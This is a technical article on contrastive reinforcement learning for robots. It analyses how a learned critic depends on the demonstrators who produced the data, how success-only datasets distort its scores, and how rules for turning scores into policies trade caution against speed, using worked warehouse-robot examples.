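# Demonstrator dependence in contrastive rewards as safeguard or misspecification

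## What a contrastive critic measures, and whose behavior it describes

Contrastive reinforcement learning methods train an agent, such as a robot or a simulated character, to reach goals without a hand-written reward. Their central part is the contrastive critic, a learned function that scores a combination of situation, action and goal. The score is higher the more often the goal followed that action in recorded data. Particular people or programs produced that data, so a high score means that the action led to the goal when they took it and then continued acting as they usually did. "Demonstrator dependence" refers to this reliance on whoever produced the data.

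Suppose a person steers a robot arm through a few hundred demonstrations of putting a cup on a shelf. An engineer fits a contrastive critic to the recordings, and the robot then practices with the critic's output as its reward. Gripping the cup by the rim earns a high score if the person usually got the cup to the shelf after gripping it that way. The grip may be a good one, or it may work only for someone who then keeps the cup level, which the robot has not learned to do. The score is the same in both cases, and whether that protects the robot or misleads it depends on what the critic estimates.

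### The quantity behind the score

A state $s$ describes the situation at one moment, here the joint angles of the arm and the position of the cup. An action $a$ is a command to the motors. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. A goal $g$ is a state that someone wants the agent to reach. The behavior policy $\beta$ is the policy or mixture of policies that produced the training data. When it is a person or a chosen expert, it is usually called the "demonstrator".

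The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly later moments lose weight. With it one can define the discounted occupancy of a goal:

$$p^{\pi}(g \mid s,a) = \sum_{k\ge 1} w_k \cdot \Pr\left[\text{agent is at } g \text{ after } k \text{ steps}\right], \qquad w_k = (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^{k-1}$$

The weights $w_k$ add up to 1, so the sum is the chance that the agent is at $g$ at a random future time, if it starts in $s$, takes action $a$ now and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Nearer times are more likely. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the average look-ahead is 100 steps.

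*Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which introduced contrastive reinforcement learning in its present form, proves that this probability is also a value in the ordinary reinforcement learning sense. Suppose the agent's reward at each step is $(1-\gamma)$ times the probability that the next state is the goal. The Q-function, which is the expected discounted sum of these rewards, then equals the discounted occupancy. For example, a policy that gets the cup onto the shelf after $T$ steps with probability $q$, and leaves it there, has a value of $q\gamma^{T-1}$. The value therefore depends on both the success rate and the speed of whoever is acting.

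So the value of taking $a$ depends on which policy acts afterward. If the behavior policy does, the value is the behavior value $Q^{\beta}$. If the best possible goal-reaching policy does, it is the optimal value $Q^{*}$, which some later critics try to estimate. Plain contrastive critics estimate $Q^{\beta}$ because of how they learn.

### How training produces the score

One round of training goes as follows.

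1. Draw a state and the action that followed it from the data.
2. Draw a delay from a geometric distribution with parameter $1-\gamma$, and take the state that many steps later in the same trajectory as the positive example $g^{+}$.
3. Take the future state of some unrelated state-action pair as the negative example $g^{-}$. In practice, as Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) explain in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, the program just shuffles the future states it has already drawn.
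4. Adjust two neural networks, $\phi$ and $\psi$, so that the inner product $f(s,a,g)=\phi(s,a)^{\top}\psi(g)$ is high for the positive and low for the negative.

The fourth step is ordinary binary classification with $f$ as the logit. The networks are trained to maximize $\log\sigma(f(s,a,g^{+})) + \log(1-\sigma(f(s,a,g^{-})))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Because recordings are finite and the geometric distribution has no upper limit, *Contrastive Value Learning* (Mazoure, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) cuts the distribution off at the end of the episode.

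The optimum follows from counting. For a given pair $(s,a)$, a state $g$ turns up as a positive with probability $p^{\beta}(g\mid s,a)$ and as a negative with probability $p(g)$, its overall frequency among future states in the data. The best classifier assigns "positive" the probability $p^{\beta}/(p^{\beta}+p)$, and the logit of that is

$$f^{*}(s,a,g)=\log p^{\beta}(g\mid s,a)-\log p(g).$$

The exponentiated critic equals $Q^{\beta}$ divided by p(g). *Three Steps at a Time* (Korniak, Dybek and colleagues, 2026) gives the result in the same behavior-policy notation, with a denominator that does not depend on the action.

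That denominator doesn't affect how actions rank for a given goal. Suppose a handle grip has a behavior value of 0.6, a rim grip has 0.3, and the cup-on-shelf state has $p(g)=0.05$. The scores are $\log 12 \approx 2.48$ and $\log 6 \approx 1.79$. A different $p(g)$ would shift both by the same amount and leave the gap at $\log 2$. The denominator does affect comparisons between goals, because a rare goal gets a higher score than a common one at equal probability of success.

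Many recent systems use a multiple-choice version of the classification called InfoNCE, in which the networks pick the true future out of a batch. Its optimum contains an extra term $c(s,a)$ that the objective does not determine. Unlike $p(g)$, this term can vary with the action, so it could change the ranking of actions. Both Mazoure and colleagues and Liu and colleagues constrain it with a penalty on the log of the summed exponentials.

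### An average over people who wanted different things

None of the four training steps uses the demonstrator's goal. If the arm passed the shelf on its way to the sink, the shelf still counts as a future state. *ViSA* (2026) describes the same relabeling for an agent that gathers data while heading for a commanded goal. The state the agent actually visits serves as a pseudo-goal, and the critic is used to approximate the value for the commanded goal.

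Lemma 4.1 of Eysenbach and colleagues makes the consequence exact. Let the data come from a policy $\pi(a\mid s,g')$ that pursued various commanded goals $g'$. The critic's optimum is then the value of the average policy behind the data:

$$p^{\beta}(g\mid s,a)=\int p^{\pi(\cdot\mid\cdot,g')}(g\mid s,a)\;p(g'\mid s,a)\;dg'$$

The weight $p(g'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that the agent was pursuing $g'$, given that it took action $a$ in state $s$. The lemma does not give the value of a policy that pursues $g$.

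The difference can reverse a ranking. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that for people taking the cup to the shelf, a handle grip has a value of 0.8 and a rim grip 0.6. Every recorded rim grip belongs to one of these people, but three quarters of the recorded handle grips belong to people taking the cup to the sink, who never put it on the shelf. The critic's values are therefore 0.2 for the handle and 0.6 for the rim, even though the handle is still the better choice for someone who wants the cup on the shelf.

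Eysenbach and colleagues partly remedied this by discarding training examples whose trajectories would have been much more or less likely under the goal actually reached than under the commanded one. They proved that their method improves a policy when it uses this filter. But the filter sometimes hurt performance in their ablations, so they left it out of the main experiments, and the averaging remains in the method as people use it. C-learning, an earlier related method, estimates the value of the policy pursuing the given goal, but its training procedure is more complicated.

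### Fixed recordings and the agent's own past

With a fixed set of demonstrations, $\beta$ never changes. A large current example is the robot foundation model PRTS, which Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) train on about 167 billion tokens of data, including robot trajectories with written instructions. They use each trajectory's own instruction as its goal, which removes most of the averaging over goals, but the critic still depends on the demonstrator. Their theorem states that the inner product recovers the log of the value of "the deterministic expert policy generating the demonstrations", plus a constant that depends only on the goal. In practice, they weight an action taken at step $t$ of a recording of length $T$ by $\gamma^{T-t}$, so the weight depends on how many more steps that demonstrator needed to finish.

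Experiments by Korniak and colleagues on OGBench, a benchmark that pairs simulated tasks with datasets of different quality, show how much the source of the data can matter. Plain contrastive reinforcement learning solved a four-by-four puzzle task in 58% of attempts after training on "play" data and in 1% after training on "noisy" data. On a single-cube task, noisy data gave the better result, with 86% against 74% for play. The datasets differ in skill, randomness and coverage, so we can't attribute the gaps to the demonstrator's follow-through (what $\beta$ does after the scored action) alone.

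The other regime has no outside demonstrator. The agent acts, stores its experience in a replay buffer, refits the critic, updates its policy and acts again. *Flow-Based Policy for Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which concerns reinforcement learning in general, describes the buffer as a mixture of historical behavior policies. A contrastive critic's "demonstrator" is therefore a mixture of the agent's own earlier versions, most of them less skilled than the current one.

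Such a critic works better than one might expect. Liu and colleagues always commanded one difficult goal during data collection, so their critic averaged over past policies but not over goals. On a task of putting a lid on a box, their agent first succeeded after 3,197 trials on average, with no rewards or demonstrations, while a random policy never succeeded in 600,000 episodes. They say they have no theoretical account of why this works. The result does show that a critic trained on incompetent behavior need not stop an agent from improving if the agent can collect better data, which a robot learning from a fixed set of recordings cannot do.

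In *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction*, Shen, Chuck and colleagues (2026) apply this loop to an air-hockey robot. They train the policy in simulation, transfer it to a real robot, and report a rise in success from 25% to 60%. They change the method by drawing positive examples more often from moments near contact between paddle and puck. Because the optimal score depends on the distribution the positives come from, this weighting means it is no longer exactly the log of $Q^{\beta}$.

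### A value that picks actions, or a reward for another learner

Eysenbach and colleagues stress that their critic is a value function, which can be used to choose actions directly "without any additional RL". A second network, the actor, learns to output the action with the highest critic score, $f(s,a,g)$. When the data are fixed, they add a behavior-cloning term, which rewards the actor for copying recorded actions. Shen and colleagues call the critic an implicit goal-reaching reward for the actor, but their actor also maximizes the critic's score for the current action, and in that sense uses the critic as a value function.

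The robot in the opening example instead treats each score as a reward and learns to maximize the discounted sum of rewards. A value already accounts for the future, so this sum counts the same future many times. The robot can collect a high reward at every step by standing just short of the shelf, in a position from which the demonstrators nearly always finished. The constant $-\log p(g)$ also stops being harmless, because adding it at every step can favor long episodes or short ones. These problems are separate from demonstrator dependence and would arise even if the critic estimated $Q^{*}$ perfectly.

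Learned rewards are widely used, but the well-documented contrastive systems mostly do not put the critic to this second use. *Dream2Reward* (2026) notes that reward models increasingly serve as objectives for training policies, and lists goal-conditioned representations among their sources. Its own reward model, built for robot manipulation, learns from positive demonstrations and is not a contrastive critic. Mazoure and colleagues use a contrastive critic to predict which states will follow, then weight separately labeled rewards by those predictions. PRTS uses the contrastive objective to shape the model's internal representations during pretraining, and trains the final action module by imitation.

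### Safeguard or misspecification

One can defend the dependence as a safeguard, because $Q^{\beta}$ gives an action no credit for a follow-through that nobody performed. If demonstrators often spilled the cup when carrying it along the table's edge, that route scores low, even if a perfect controller might manage it well. More broadly, research on offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset without trying actions itself, argues that a critic's estimates may be unreliable for actions the data do not support. *Value-Guided Repulsion for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this as the reason for penalties that keep a policy near the behavior policy, and Mazoure and colleagues add their behavior-cloning term for a similar reason. Both remedies act on the policy, so they are only indirect support for treating the critic's own dependence as a safeguard.

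The opposing view is that the score is misspecified, because it measures the prospects of someone other than the agent. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) tests this problem in a simulated corridor where a short route runs beside lava and a changing wind can push the agent in. The expert demonstrator senses the wind and waits when it is unfavorable, but the learner cannot sense it. Forward moves on the short route nearly always end well in the demonstrations, so the critic overvalues them, and standard contrastive reinforcement learning reached the goal in only 51% of attempts. A variant that assumes bad outcomes where the data leave them uncertain reached it in 92%, always by the safe route, which takes about 39 steps instead of 13. This case is especially hard because the hidden information makes even the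 immediate result of an action in the data misleading. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) describes a similar problem with another kind of value estimate. In its walking-robot example, values taken from an incompetent demonstrator penalize the stable stance that the learner needs.

Both views draw on several literatures, but none of these works argues for either view as a general position on contrastive critics. The safeguard view draws mainly on concerns about unsupported actions in offline reinforcement learning, and the misspecification view on concerns about hidden influences in causal inference. Among these works, only Huang and colleagues test a contrastive critic on demonstrations where the expert and the learner can perceive different things, using the corridor and two other simulated mazes.

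## How a demonstrator's habits enter the score

Demonstrators differ in how often they choose an action and in what they usually do after it. A perfectly trained contrastive critic scores an action based on what the demonstrator does afterward, so a rare action can outscore a common one, and a good action can score badly because the demonstrator rarely followed through on it.

### Why the frequency of an action cancels

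Let $d(s)$ be the share of the data that comes from state $s$, and $\beta(a\mid s)$ the share of visits to $s$ on which the behavior policy took action $a$. Training draws the pair $(s,a)$ with probability $d(s)\,\beta(a\mid s)$ for positive and negative examples alike. The exponentiated score of the best critic is the frequency of a combination among the positives, divided by its frequency among the negatives:

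$$\exp f^{*}(s,a,g)=\frac{d(s)\,\beta(a\mid s)\,p^{\beta}(g\mid s,a)}{d(s)\,\beta(a\mid s)\,p(g)}=\frac{p^{\beta}(g\mid s,a)}{p(g)}$$

The factor $\beta(a\mid s)$ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. Huang and colleagues use the same cancellation in a proof about their modified critic. Their proof also shows that the training objective determines the score only for state-action pairs that occur in the data, so an action that nobody took could score high or low.

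The cancellation can also hold for the multiple-choice loss, InfoNCE. In *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025) train the networks to pick the right state-action pair for a given goal, rather than the reverse. The term that the loss leaves undetermined then depends only on the goal, so it can't change how actions rank.

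The behavior policy's later choices do not cancel. If the goal is absorbing, meaning that the agent stays there once it arrives, the behavior value obeys

$$Q^{\beta}(s,a)=\Pr(g\mid s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'\neq g}\Pr(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{a'}\beta(a'\mid s')\,Q^{\beta}(s',a').$$

The scored action's own probability is missing from this equation, but the probability of every later action $a'$ is in it. (If the agent can return to $s$, the probability of $a$ counts on the later visit.)

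The critic alone does not penalize unfamiliar actions. In the lava corridor of Huang and colleagues, 952 of the 1,000 demonstrations took the short route and 48 took the safe one, and all of them reached the goal. At their discount of 0.99, arriving on step 13 is worth 0.886 and arriving on step 39 is worth 0.683. An ideal critic would score the short route higher by this margin even if 48 demonstrations had taken it and 952 had taken the safe one. That ranking is wrong for a learner that cannot sense the wind, because the short route is worth only about 0.45 at the learner's actual success rate.

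An action's frequency does matter in practice, for two reasons outside the formula. First, the estimate is noisy when there are few examples. An action that succeeds half the time has a one-in-eight chance of succeeding in all three of its recorded uses. Second, the actor may have a behavior-cloning term, which directly favors common actions. In the corridor, Huang and colleagues drew the actor's training examples evenly over distinct state-action pairs so that the many short-route decisions would not outweigh the few safe-route ones.

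### A detour and two shortcuts

Suppose a warehouse robot stands at a fork and has to reach a charging dock. An operator has steered it from this fork many times, and the critic learns from the recordings. The discount is 0.9 and the dock is absorbing, so arriving on step $k$ is worth $0.9^{k-1}$. The detour along the main aisle takes four steps and the operator always completes it, so its value is $0.9^{3}=0.729$.

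Shortcut A1 is a wide, harmless gap between two shelves and takes two steps. The operator usually leaves it halfway to do another job and completes it 18% of the time. The shortcut's behavior value is $0.18\times0.9=0.162$, although a robot that drove straight through would get 0.9.

Shortcut A2 also takes two steps, but the gap is narrow. The operator backs out halfway in 80% of cases and drives on in the other 20%. One in ten attempts to drive through ends in a crash that disables the robot. The behavior value is $0.2\times0.9\times0.9=0.162$, and the optimal value is $0.9\times0.9=0.81$. For both gaps, we assume that an operator who does not drive on never reaches the dock in that recording.

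The table also includes shortcut B, which is the same narrow gap as A2 with an operator who never backs out.

| Route | Steps | Operator drives on | Crashes when driving on | Value in the recordings | Optimal value | Score relative to detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detour | 4 | always | never | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0 |
| A1 | 2 | 18% | never | 0.162 | 0.900 | −1.50 |
| A2 | 2 | 20% | 10% | 0.162 | 0.810 | −1.50 |
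| B | 2 | always | 10% | 0.810 | 0.810 | +0.11 |
| B, crashes deleted | 2 | always | none recorded | 0.900 | 0.810 | +0.21 |

At the fork, the critic scores the detour above A1 and above A2 by the same amount, $\ln(0.729/0.162)=\ln 4.5=1.50$. In A2, the operator's caution keeps the robot out of a gap where it might crash, but in A1, the operator's other errands send it the long way round for nothing.

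The recordings do contain the difference between A1 and A2. At the halfway point, driving on has a behavior value of 1 in A1 and 0.9 in A2. But the score at the fork multiplies this value by the operator's chance of driving on, which is 0.18 in A1 and 0.2 in A2, so the product is 0.18 in both.

How much a habit lowers the score depends on what the demonstrator does instead. If the operator backed out of A1 after one step and then took the detour, the robot would arrive on step six, which is worth 0.590. The behavior value of A1 would rise to $0.162+0.82\times0.590=0.646$, and the critic's preference for the detour would shrink from 1.50 to 0.12. Slowness also lowers the score. If the operator always completes A1 but pauses for three steps on the way, the robot arrives on step five, which is worth 0.656, and the detour still scores higher.

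### When several people made the recordings

With more than one demonstrator, the score again depends on frequency, though less obviously. Suppose two operators each visit the fork 100 times. Once inside A1, the first always completes it and the second never does. If the first enters on 45 visits and the second on 5, then 90% of entries reach the dock and A1 is worth 0.81, more than the detour. If the first instead enters on only 5 visits, 50% of entries reach the dock and A1 is worth 0.45, less than the detour, even though neither operator has changed what they do inside the gap.

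As with commanded goals, the score averages over people, weighting each by how often they took the action. Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) state the general result in *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*. They train models to generate future states rather than score them, but one of their training methods draws future states from recorded trajectories as a contrastive critic does. With finite recordings from several policies, this method learns a mixture of the policies' futures, each weighted by the probability that its policy was acting, given the state and action.

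That mixture generally differs from the future of a single policy that blends everyone's habits. Such a policy could start one person's route and finish another's, while in a recorded trajectory the same person normally stays in control to the end. A rare action that only experts take can therefore score very well, because the data contain only what experts did after it. Whether that high score is useful depends on whether the agent can continue as the experts do.

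### A shortcut that the operator always finishes

Shortcut B has a behavior value of 0.81, so the critic scores it higher than the detour. B differs from A2 only in its operator: the gap is just as narrow, and the robot crashes just as often when it drives on. The low score in A2 protected the robot because the operator there was cautious, and a bolder operator removes that protection.

Preferring B is not an error by the critic's own standard. The reward that Eysenbach and colleagues define counts only reaching the goal, so a crash lowers the value of B only because the robot fails to arrive. Stopping harmlessly in the gap one time in ten would lower it by the same amount. If a crash had a penalty $c$, on a scale where arriving on the first step is worth 1, shortcut B would be worth $0.81-0.09c$. This is because the crash has a probability of 0.1 and comes on the second step. The detour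 would then be better for any $c$ above 0.9. The claim that A2's low score protects the robot depends on some such penalty, since the optimal value is also higher for the narrow gap than for the detour.

The critic's ranking also depends on the discount. At 0.9, saving two steps is worth more than avoiding a 10% chance of never arriving. At 0.99, the detour is worth 0.970 and B only 0.891, so the critic ranks the detour higher. The ranking switches at a discount of about 0.949. An engineer who raises the discount so that the agent looks further ahead may therefore make it more cautious, but the critic still does not account for damage.

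If the recordings continue after a crash, the critic can score the wrecked robot as a goal, like any other state. The probability behind that score is 0 for A1, 0.018 for A2 and 0.09 for B, so it separates the two shortcuts that look identical when the dock is the goal. The standard actor does not use this probability to avoid crashes. Eysenbach and colleagues train it on random goals from the data, so a recorded crash can be one of the goals it learns to reach. A penalty for damage would require extending the method beyond goal-reaching to arbitrary rewards, which they acknowledge is an open problem.

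The faults in A1 and B therefore have different causes. A1 scores badly because of what the operator does afterward, and an operator who drove straight through would raise its value to 0.9. This is behavior-policy dependence in the proper sense. B is faulty because the objective doesn't penalize harm. Neither changing the operator nor using a critic that estimates $Q^{*}$ would add that penalty. Such a critic would correct A1 but would also send the robot into A2.

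Myers and colleagues call it an open question whether the A1 kind of error is larger than the errors of methods that aim at $Q^{*}$. They observe that methods trained on recorded futures often outperform Q-learning methods, which repeatedly update their estimates from their own earlier ones and can accumulate errors.

### Recordings without the failures

Suppose someone deletes the crashed episodes before training. Every remaining trip through B reaches the dock, so B's value in the recordings rises from 0.81 to 0.9, although neither the operator nor the gap has changed. Because of this selective recording, the critic no longer estimates the behavior value of the operator who produced the data. Adding a penalty for crashes, however large, would not help, because the data no longer contain any. A higher discount would not help either, since B now beats the detour at every discount below 1.

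Partial deletion has a milder effect. If an action truly succeeds with probability $q$ and the curators keep a share $r$ of its failures, it appears to succeed with probability

$$q'=\frac{q}{q+r(1-q)}.$$

With half the crashes removed, B appears to succeed 94.7% of the time. The inflation is greatest for the actions that fail most often, so the filter favors the actions that should score lowest.

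A stricter filter keeps only episodes that reached the goal, which removes the crashes and also the trips on which the operator turned off or backed out. The critic then scores A1, A2 and B at 0.9 each, above the detour. This corrects the misleading score of A1 but also removes the caution that protected the robot in A2. A critic can learn from a demonstrator's reluctance only if the recordings include abandoned attempts.

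Robot learning datasets often keep only successful episodes. The survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) describes most datasets as strongly biased toward successful expert demonstrations, with failures and near-failures often missing or only coarsely labeled. *MiniVLA-Nav v1* (2026), a simulated navigation dataset, contains 1,174 episodes, all successful, with an acknowledged bias toward approach paths without obstacles. In *Mind2Act World* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, a scripted expert performs each task, and the dataset includes only episodes that earn the full score and in which the robot's arms touch neither themselves nor each other. If some movement made the arms collide one time in ten, a critic trained on these episodes would have no evidence of the collisions.

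These datasets serve robot learning broadly, so they show that the practice exists but not how much it distorts a contrastive critic. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) provides a related measurement. Its model predicts what a surgical robot's policy will do, so that researchers can estimate the policy's success rate in simulation. The version trained only on successes had a mean bias error of 0.325 in its estimated success rates, against 0.140 for a version that also learned from failures, though the extra data may account for part of the improvement. The two versions differed much less in how badly they misordered policies, scoring 0.146 and 0.129. A critic only has to rank actions, so a uniform bias would not harm it, but deletion is rarely uniform. In the warehouse, it removes a tenth of the trips through B and none of the detours.

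A dataset can lack failures even if nobody deleted them. In the lava corridor, the expert never failed because it could sense the wind. Keeping failures in the data does not solve the problem of hidden information either. Huang and colleagues also built a maze in which hidden swamps can trap the agent. Of the 6,600 episodes in that dataset, 1,451 ended in a trap, but standard contrastive reinforcement learning still never took the safe detour and succeeded only 35% of the time.

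Selective recording also differs from a known problem with relabeling reached states as goals. *USHER* (Schramm, Deng and colleagues, 2022) examines this problem in hindsight experience replay, which combines relabeling with Q-learning. If an accident can keep the robot from a goal, relabeling selects that goal only from trajectories in which the accident did not happen. In the paper's small grid example, the method preferred a short path through an area with a 75% chance of stopping the robot. An ideal contrastive critic with complete recordings also relabels, but it avoids this bias because crashed trajectories still supply positive examples of the crash state, which take probability away from the dock. Deleting those trajectories removes that correction.

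Putting failures back into a dataset is hard because they need to come from the same demonstrators. *Robometer* (2026), which presents a reward model for robots, adds random noise to successful demonstrations to create failures for a dataset that contained only successes. This can teach a model what failure looks like, but it doesn't show how often the demonstrators failed, which is the frequency a contrastive critic needs. *Rollout then Recycle* (2026) offers 2,288 real failures from tests of seven robot policies, alongside 600 human demonstrations that are all labeled successful. A contrastive critic trained on the whole collection would learn mostly about the failures of those policies, whose episodes outnumber the demonstrations by five to one.

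## What policy optimization does with the demonstrator's habits

A critic only scores actions. A separate rule turns the scores into a policy and determines how far the agent departs from the demonstrator. Suppose the operator takes shortcut B, the narrow gap where one trip in ten ends in a crash, on 5% of visits to the fork and the detour on the other 95%. At a discount of 0.9, B has a behavior value of 0.81 and the detour 0.729. With the same recordings and ideal critic, the robot takes B on 5.5% of visits under one common rule and on every visit under another.

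### Three ways to turn the score into a policy

The simplest rule is greedy maximization, which Eysenbach and colleagues use when the agent collects its own data. Under an ideal critic, the best policy always takes the action with the highest $Q^{\beta}$. A greedy robot therefore takes B every time, even though B scores only 0.11 above the detour. The operator's reluctance to enter B has no effect, because $\beta(a\mid s)$ canceled out of the critic and greedy maximization does not reintroduce it.

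On image-based tasks, Eysenbach and colleagues also give the actor an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness. If the bonus has weight $\alpha$, the best policy is proportional to $(Q^{\beta})^{1/\alpha}$. At $\alpha=1$ the robot enters B on 53% of visits. The bonus pulls the policy toward choosing evenly among actions rather than toward the demonstrator.

For fixed recordings they use a second rule, which adds a behavior-cloning term with weight $\lambda$:

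$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[(1-\lambda)\,f(s,a,g)+\lambda\log\pi(a_{\text{data}}\mid s,g)\big]$$

Here $a$ is the policy's own action and $a_{\text{data}}$ is the recorded one. At $\lambda=1$ the critic has no effect, and the objective reduces to goal-conditioned behavior cloning.

The third rule, success conditioning, imitates the actions taken in those trajectories that reached the goal. Bayes' rule gives the resulting policy:

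$$\pi_{+}(a\mid s,g)=\frac{\beta(a\mid s)\,Q^{\beta}(s,a,g)}{V^{\beta}(s,g)},\qquad V^{\beta}(s,g)=\sum_{a}\beta(a\mid s)\,Q^{\beta}(s,a,g)$$

At the fork, $V^{\beta}=0.05\times0.81+0.95\times0.729=0.733$, so the share of B rises from 5% to $0.0405/0.733=5.5\%$.

This rule can also be written as a penalized form of greedy maximization. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_a\pi(a)\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}$ measures how far a policy has moved from the behavior policy. For any policy $\pi$,

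$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\log Q^{\beta}\big]-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\log V^{\beta}-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{+}).$$

The right-hand side is largest when $\pi=\pi_{+}$. Success conditioning therefore maximizes $\log Q^{\beta}$ minus the divergence from $\beta$. Since $f$ differs from $\log Q^{\beta}$ only by a constant for each goal, one can compute the same policy from a contrastive critic. (Under some assumptions, a single improvement step with a penalty on the policy is equivalent to regularizing the critic instead.)

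The second and third rules can coincide. In their offline experiments, Eysenbach and colleagues pair each recorded action with a state that came later in the same trajectory. The cloning term then imitates actions that led to the given goal, so the optimum at $\lambda=1$ is $\pi_{+}$. If they paired actions with random goals, the term would imitate $\beta$.

The two penalties treat unrecorded actions differently. The KL divergence becomes infinite if the policy takes an action that $\beta$ never took, so success conditioning gives such actions zero probability. The cloning term becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to an action it should imitate, but it can stay finite when the policy takes new actions. Suppose a state has one recorded action and one unrecorded action, and the critic mistakenly scores the unrecorded one higher by 2. With the cloning term at $\lambda=0.5$,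 the best policy takes the unrecorded action half the time.

### How a rare habit becomes the usual one

An engineer who finds success conditioning too timid can weight the critic more heavily. Maximizing $k\log Q^{\beta}-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)$ gives $\pi\propto\beta\,(Q^{\beta})^{k}$. At $k=0$ this policy copies the demonstrator, at $k=1$ it is success conditioning, and as $k$ grows it approaches greedy choice among the recorded actions. At the fork, the odds of B against the detour are

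$$\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times\left(\frac{0.81}{0.729}\right)^{k}=\frac{0.05}{0.95}\times\left(\frac{10}{9}\right)^{k}.$$

| Policy | Share of visits through B | Crashes per 1,000 visits | Trips that reach the dock | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator ($k=0$) | 5% | 5 | 99.5% | 0.733 |
| Success conditioning ($k=1$) | 5.5% | 5.5 | 99.4% | 0.733 |
| $k=10$ | 13% | 13 | 98.7% | 0.740 |
| $k=30$ | 55% | 55 | 94.5% | 0.774 |
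| $k=100$ | 99.95% | 100 | 90.0% | 0.810 |
| Greedy | 100% | 100 | 90.0% | 0.810 |

Choosing actions greedily raises the discounted value by about 10% and the number of crashes twentyfold. The robot reaches the dock less often than the operator did, yet the discounted value is higher because each successful trip takes two fewer steps. A rare unsafe habit with a slightly higher score is enough to cause this, even if the critic has no errors.

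The weight $\lambda$ has a similar effect. If the cloning term imitates $\pi_{+}$, the best policy takes B on 6.1% of visits at $\lambda=0.5$, 22% at $\lambda=0.1$ and 91% at $\lambda=0.01$. These figures assume that the policy can assign any probabilities to the two routes. A network that outputs a single bell curve over steering commands could not split its choices between them as cleanly.

The same arithmetic amplifies rare good habits. If the gap in B were harmless and its value of 0.81 reflected only a delay, the table would describe a robot learning a better route from the one trip in twenty on which the operator used it. Benchmarks that count only successes reward this kind of learning. Eysenbach and colleagues tested offline methods on AntMaze, a set of simulated mazes for a four-legged robot. On one dataset from the largest maze, behavior cloning without goals succeeded in 0% of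 attempts, goal-conditioned behavior cloning in 32.4%, and a contrastive critic with a cloning term in 48.6%. Across the six datasets, the contrastive method beat goal-conditioned cloning by a median of 15 percentage points. They trained the actor on the minimum of several critics, so the gain comes from a somewhat cautious version of the second rule. The benchmark also has no equivalent of the crash penalty.

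### A step whose size comes from the data

Success conditioning barely moved at the fork because it exactly solves a trust-region problem, as Russo (2026) proves in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. Trust-region methods look for the largest improvement within a set distance of the old policy, because estimates made from the old policy's data become less reliable further away. An engineer usually chooses that distance, but in success conditioning the data determine it.

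The quantity to maximize is the expected advantage $A^{\beta}=Q^{\beta}-V^{\beta}$ of the new policy's actions, summed over the states that the old policy visits. The constraint limits the $\chi^2$ divergence, averaged over the states in successful trajectories:

$$\chi^{2}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)=\sum_{a}\frac{(\pi(a\mid s)-\beta(a\mid s))^{2}}{\beta(a\mid s)}$$

The radius is the average, over the same states, of what Russo calls action-influence. This is the variance of $Q^{\beta}$ across the behavior policy's own actions, divided by the square of its mean:

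$$\mathcal{I}(s)=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{a\sim\beta}\,[Q^{\beta}(s,a)]}{V^{\beta}(s)^{2}}$$

This is consistent with the KL formula above, because success conditioning maximizes both the logarithm of the value under a KL penalty and the value itself under a $\chi^2$ limit.

Three quantities are equal at every state:

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{+}}[A^{\beta}(s,a)]}{V^{\beta}(s)}=\chi^{2}(\pi_{+}\,\|\,\beta)=\mathcal{I}(s)$$

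The proof uses $\pi_{+}/\beta=Q^{\beta}/V^{\beta}$, which makes the relative change in an action's probability $A^{\beta}/V^{\beta}$. Squaring this and averaging over $\beta$ gives both the $\chi^2$ divergence and the action-influence. Averaging the advantage over $\pi_{+}$ gives the same sum of squares, because the average advantage under $\beta$ is zero.

Russo illustrates the weakness of the method with two slot-machine arms that pay out with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. The behavior policy pulls each arm half the time and succeeds with probability 0.5. The success-conditioned policy pulls them with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, which raises the success rate to 0.50005 and closes 1% of the gap to the best policy. Both the relative improvement and the action-influence are 0.0001.

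The identity also holds at the fork if we read the discount as a 10% chance of running out of time before each step after the first. "Success" then means reaching the dock in time. The action-influence is $0.05\times0.95\times0.081^{2}/0.733^{2}\approx0.0006$. The expected behavior value of the chosen route rises from 0.73305 to 0.73348, also a relative gain of about 0.0006. Success conditioning changes the policy little because the operator rarely varies the route and the routes have similar values.

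Actual performance can improve by more than the identity gives, because the agent also makes better choices later. Suppose the operator splits visits evenly between the detour and the harmless shortcut A1, and still abandons most trips through A1. The identity gives a relative gain of 40% at the fork. But success conditioning also changes the choice halfway through A1. Every successful trip through A1 continued from there, so the new policy always continues, and the actual gain is 71%. Russo proves that the actual relative improvement is never below the action-influence at any state.

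#### How conservative the step is

The $\chi^2$ limit is especially strict about rare actions. If the demonstrator takes an action with small probability $\delta$, the optimized policy can raise that probability to roughly $\sqrt{\delta}$ under a fixed $\chi^2$ budget, but to roughly $1/\log(1/\delta)$ under a fixed budget for $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\beta)$. With a budget of 0.1 and an action the demonstrator takes once in a million visits, the maximum probability is about 0.03% under $\chi^2$ and 1.2% under KL.

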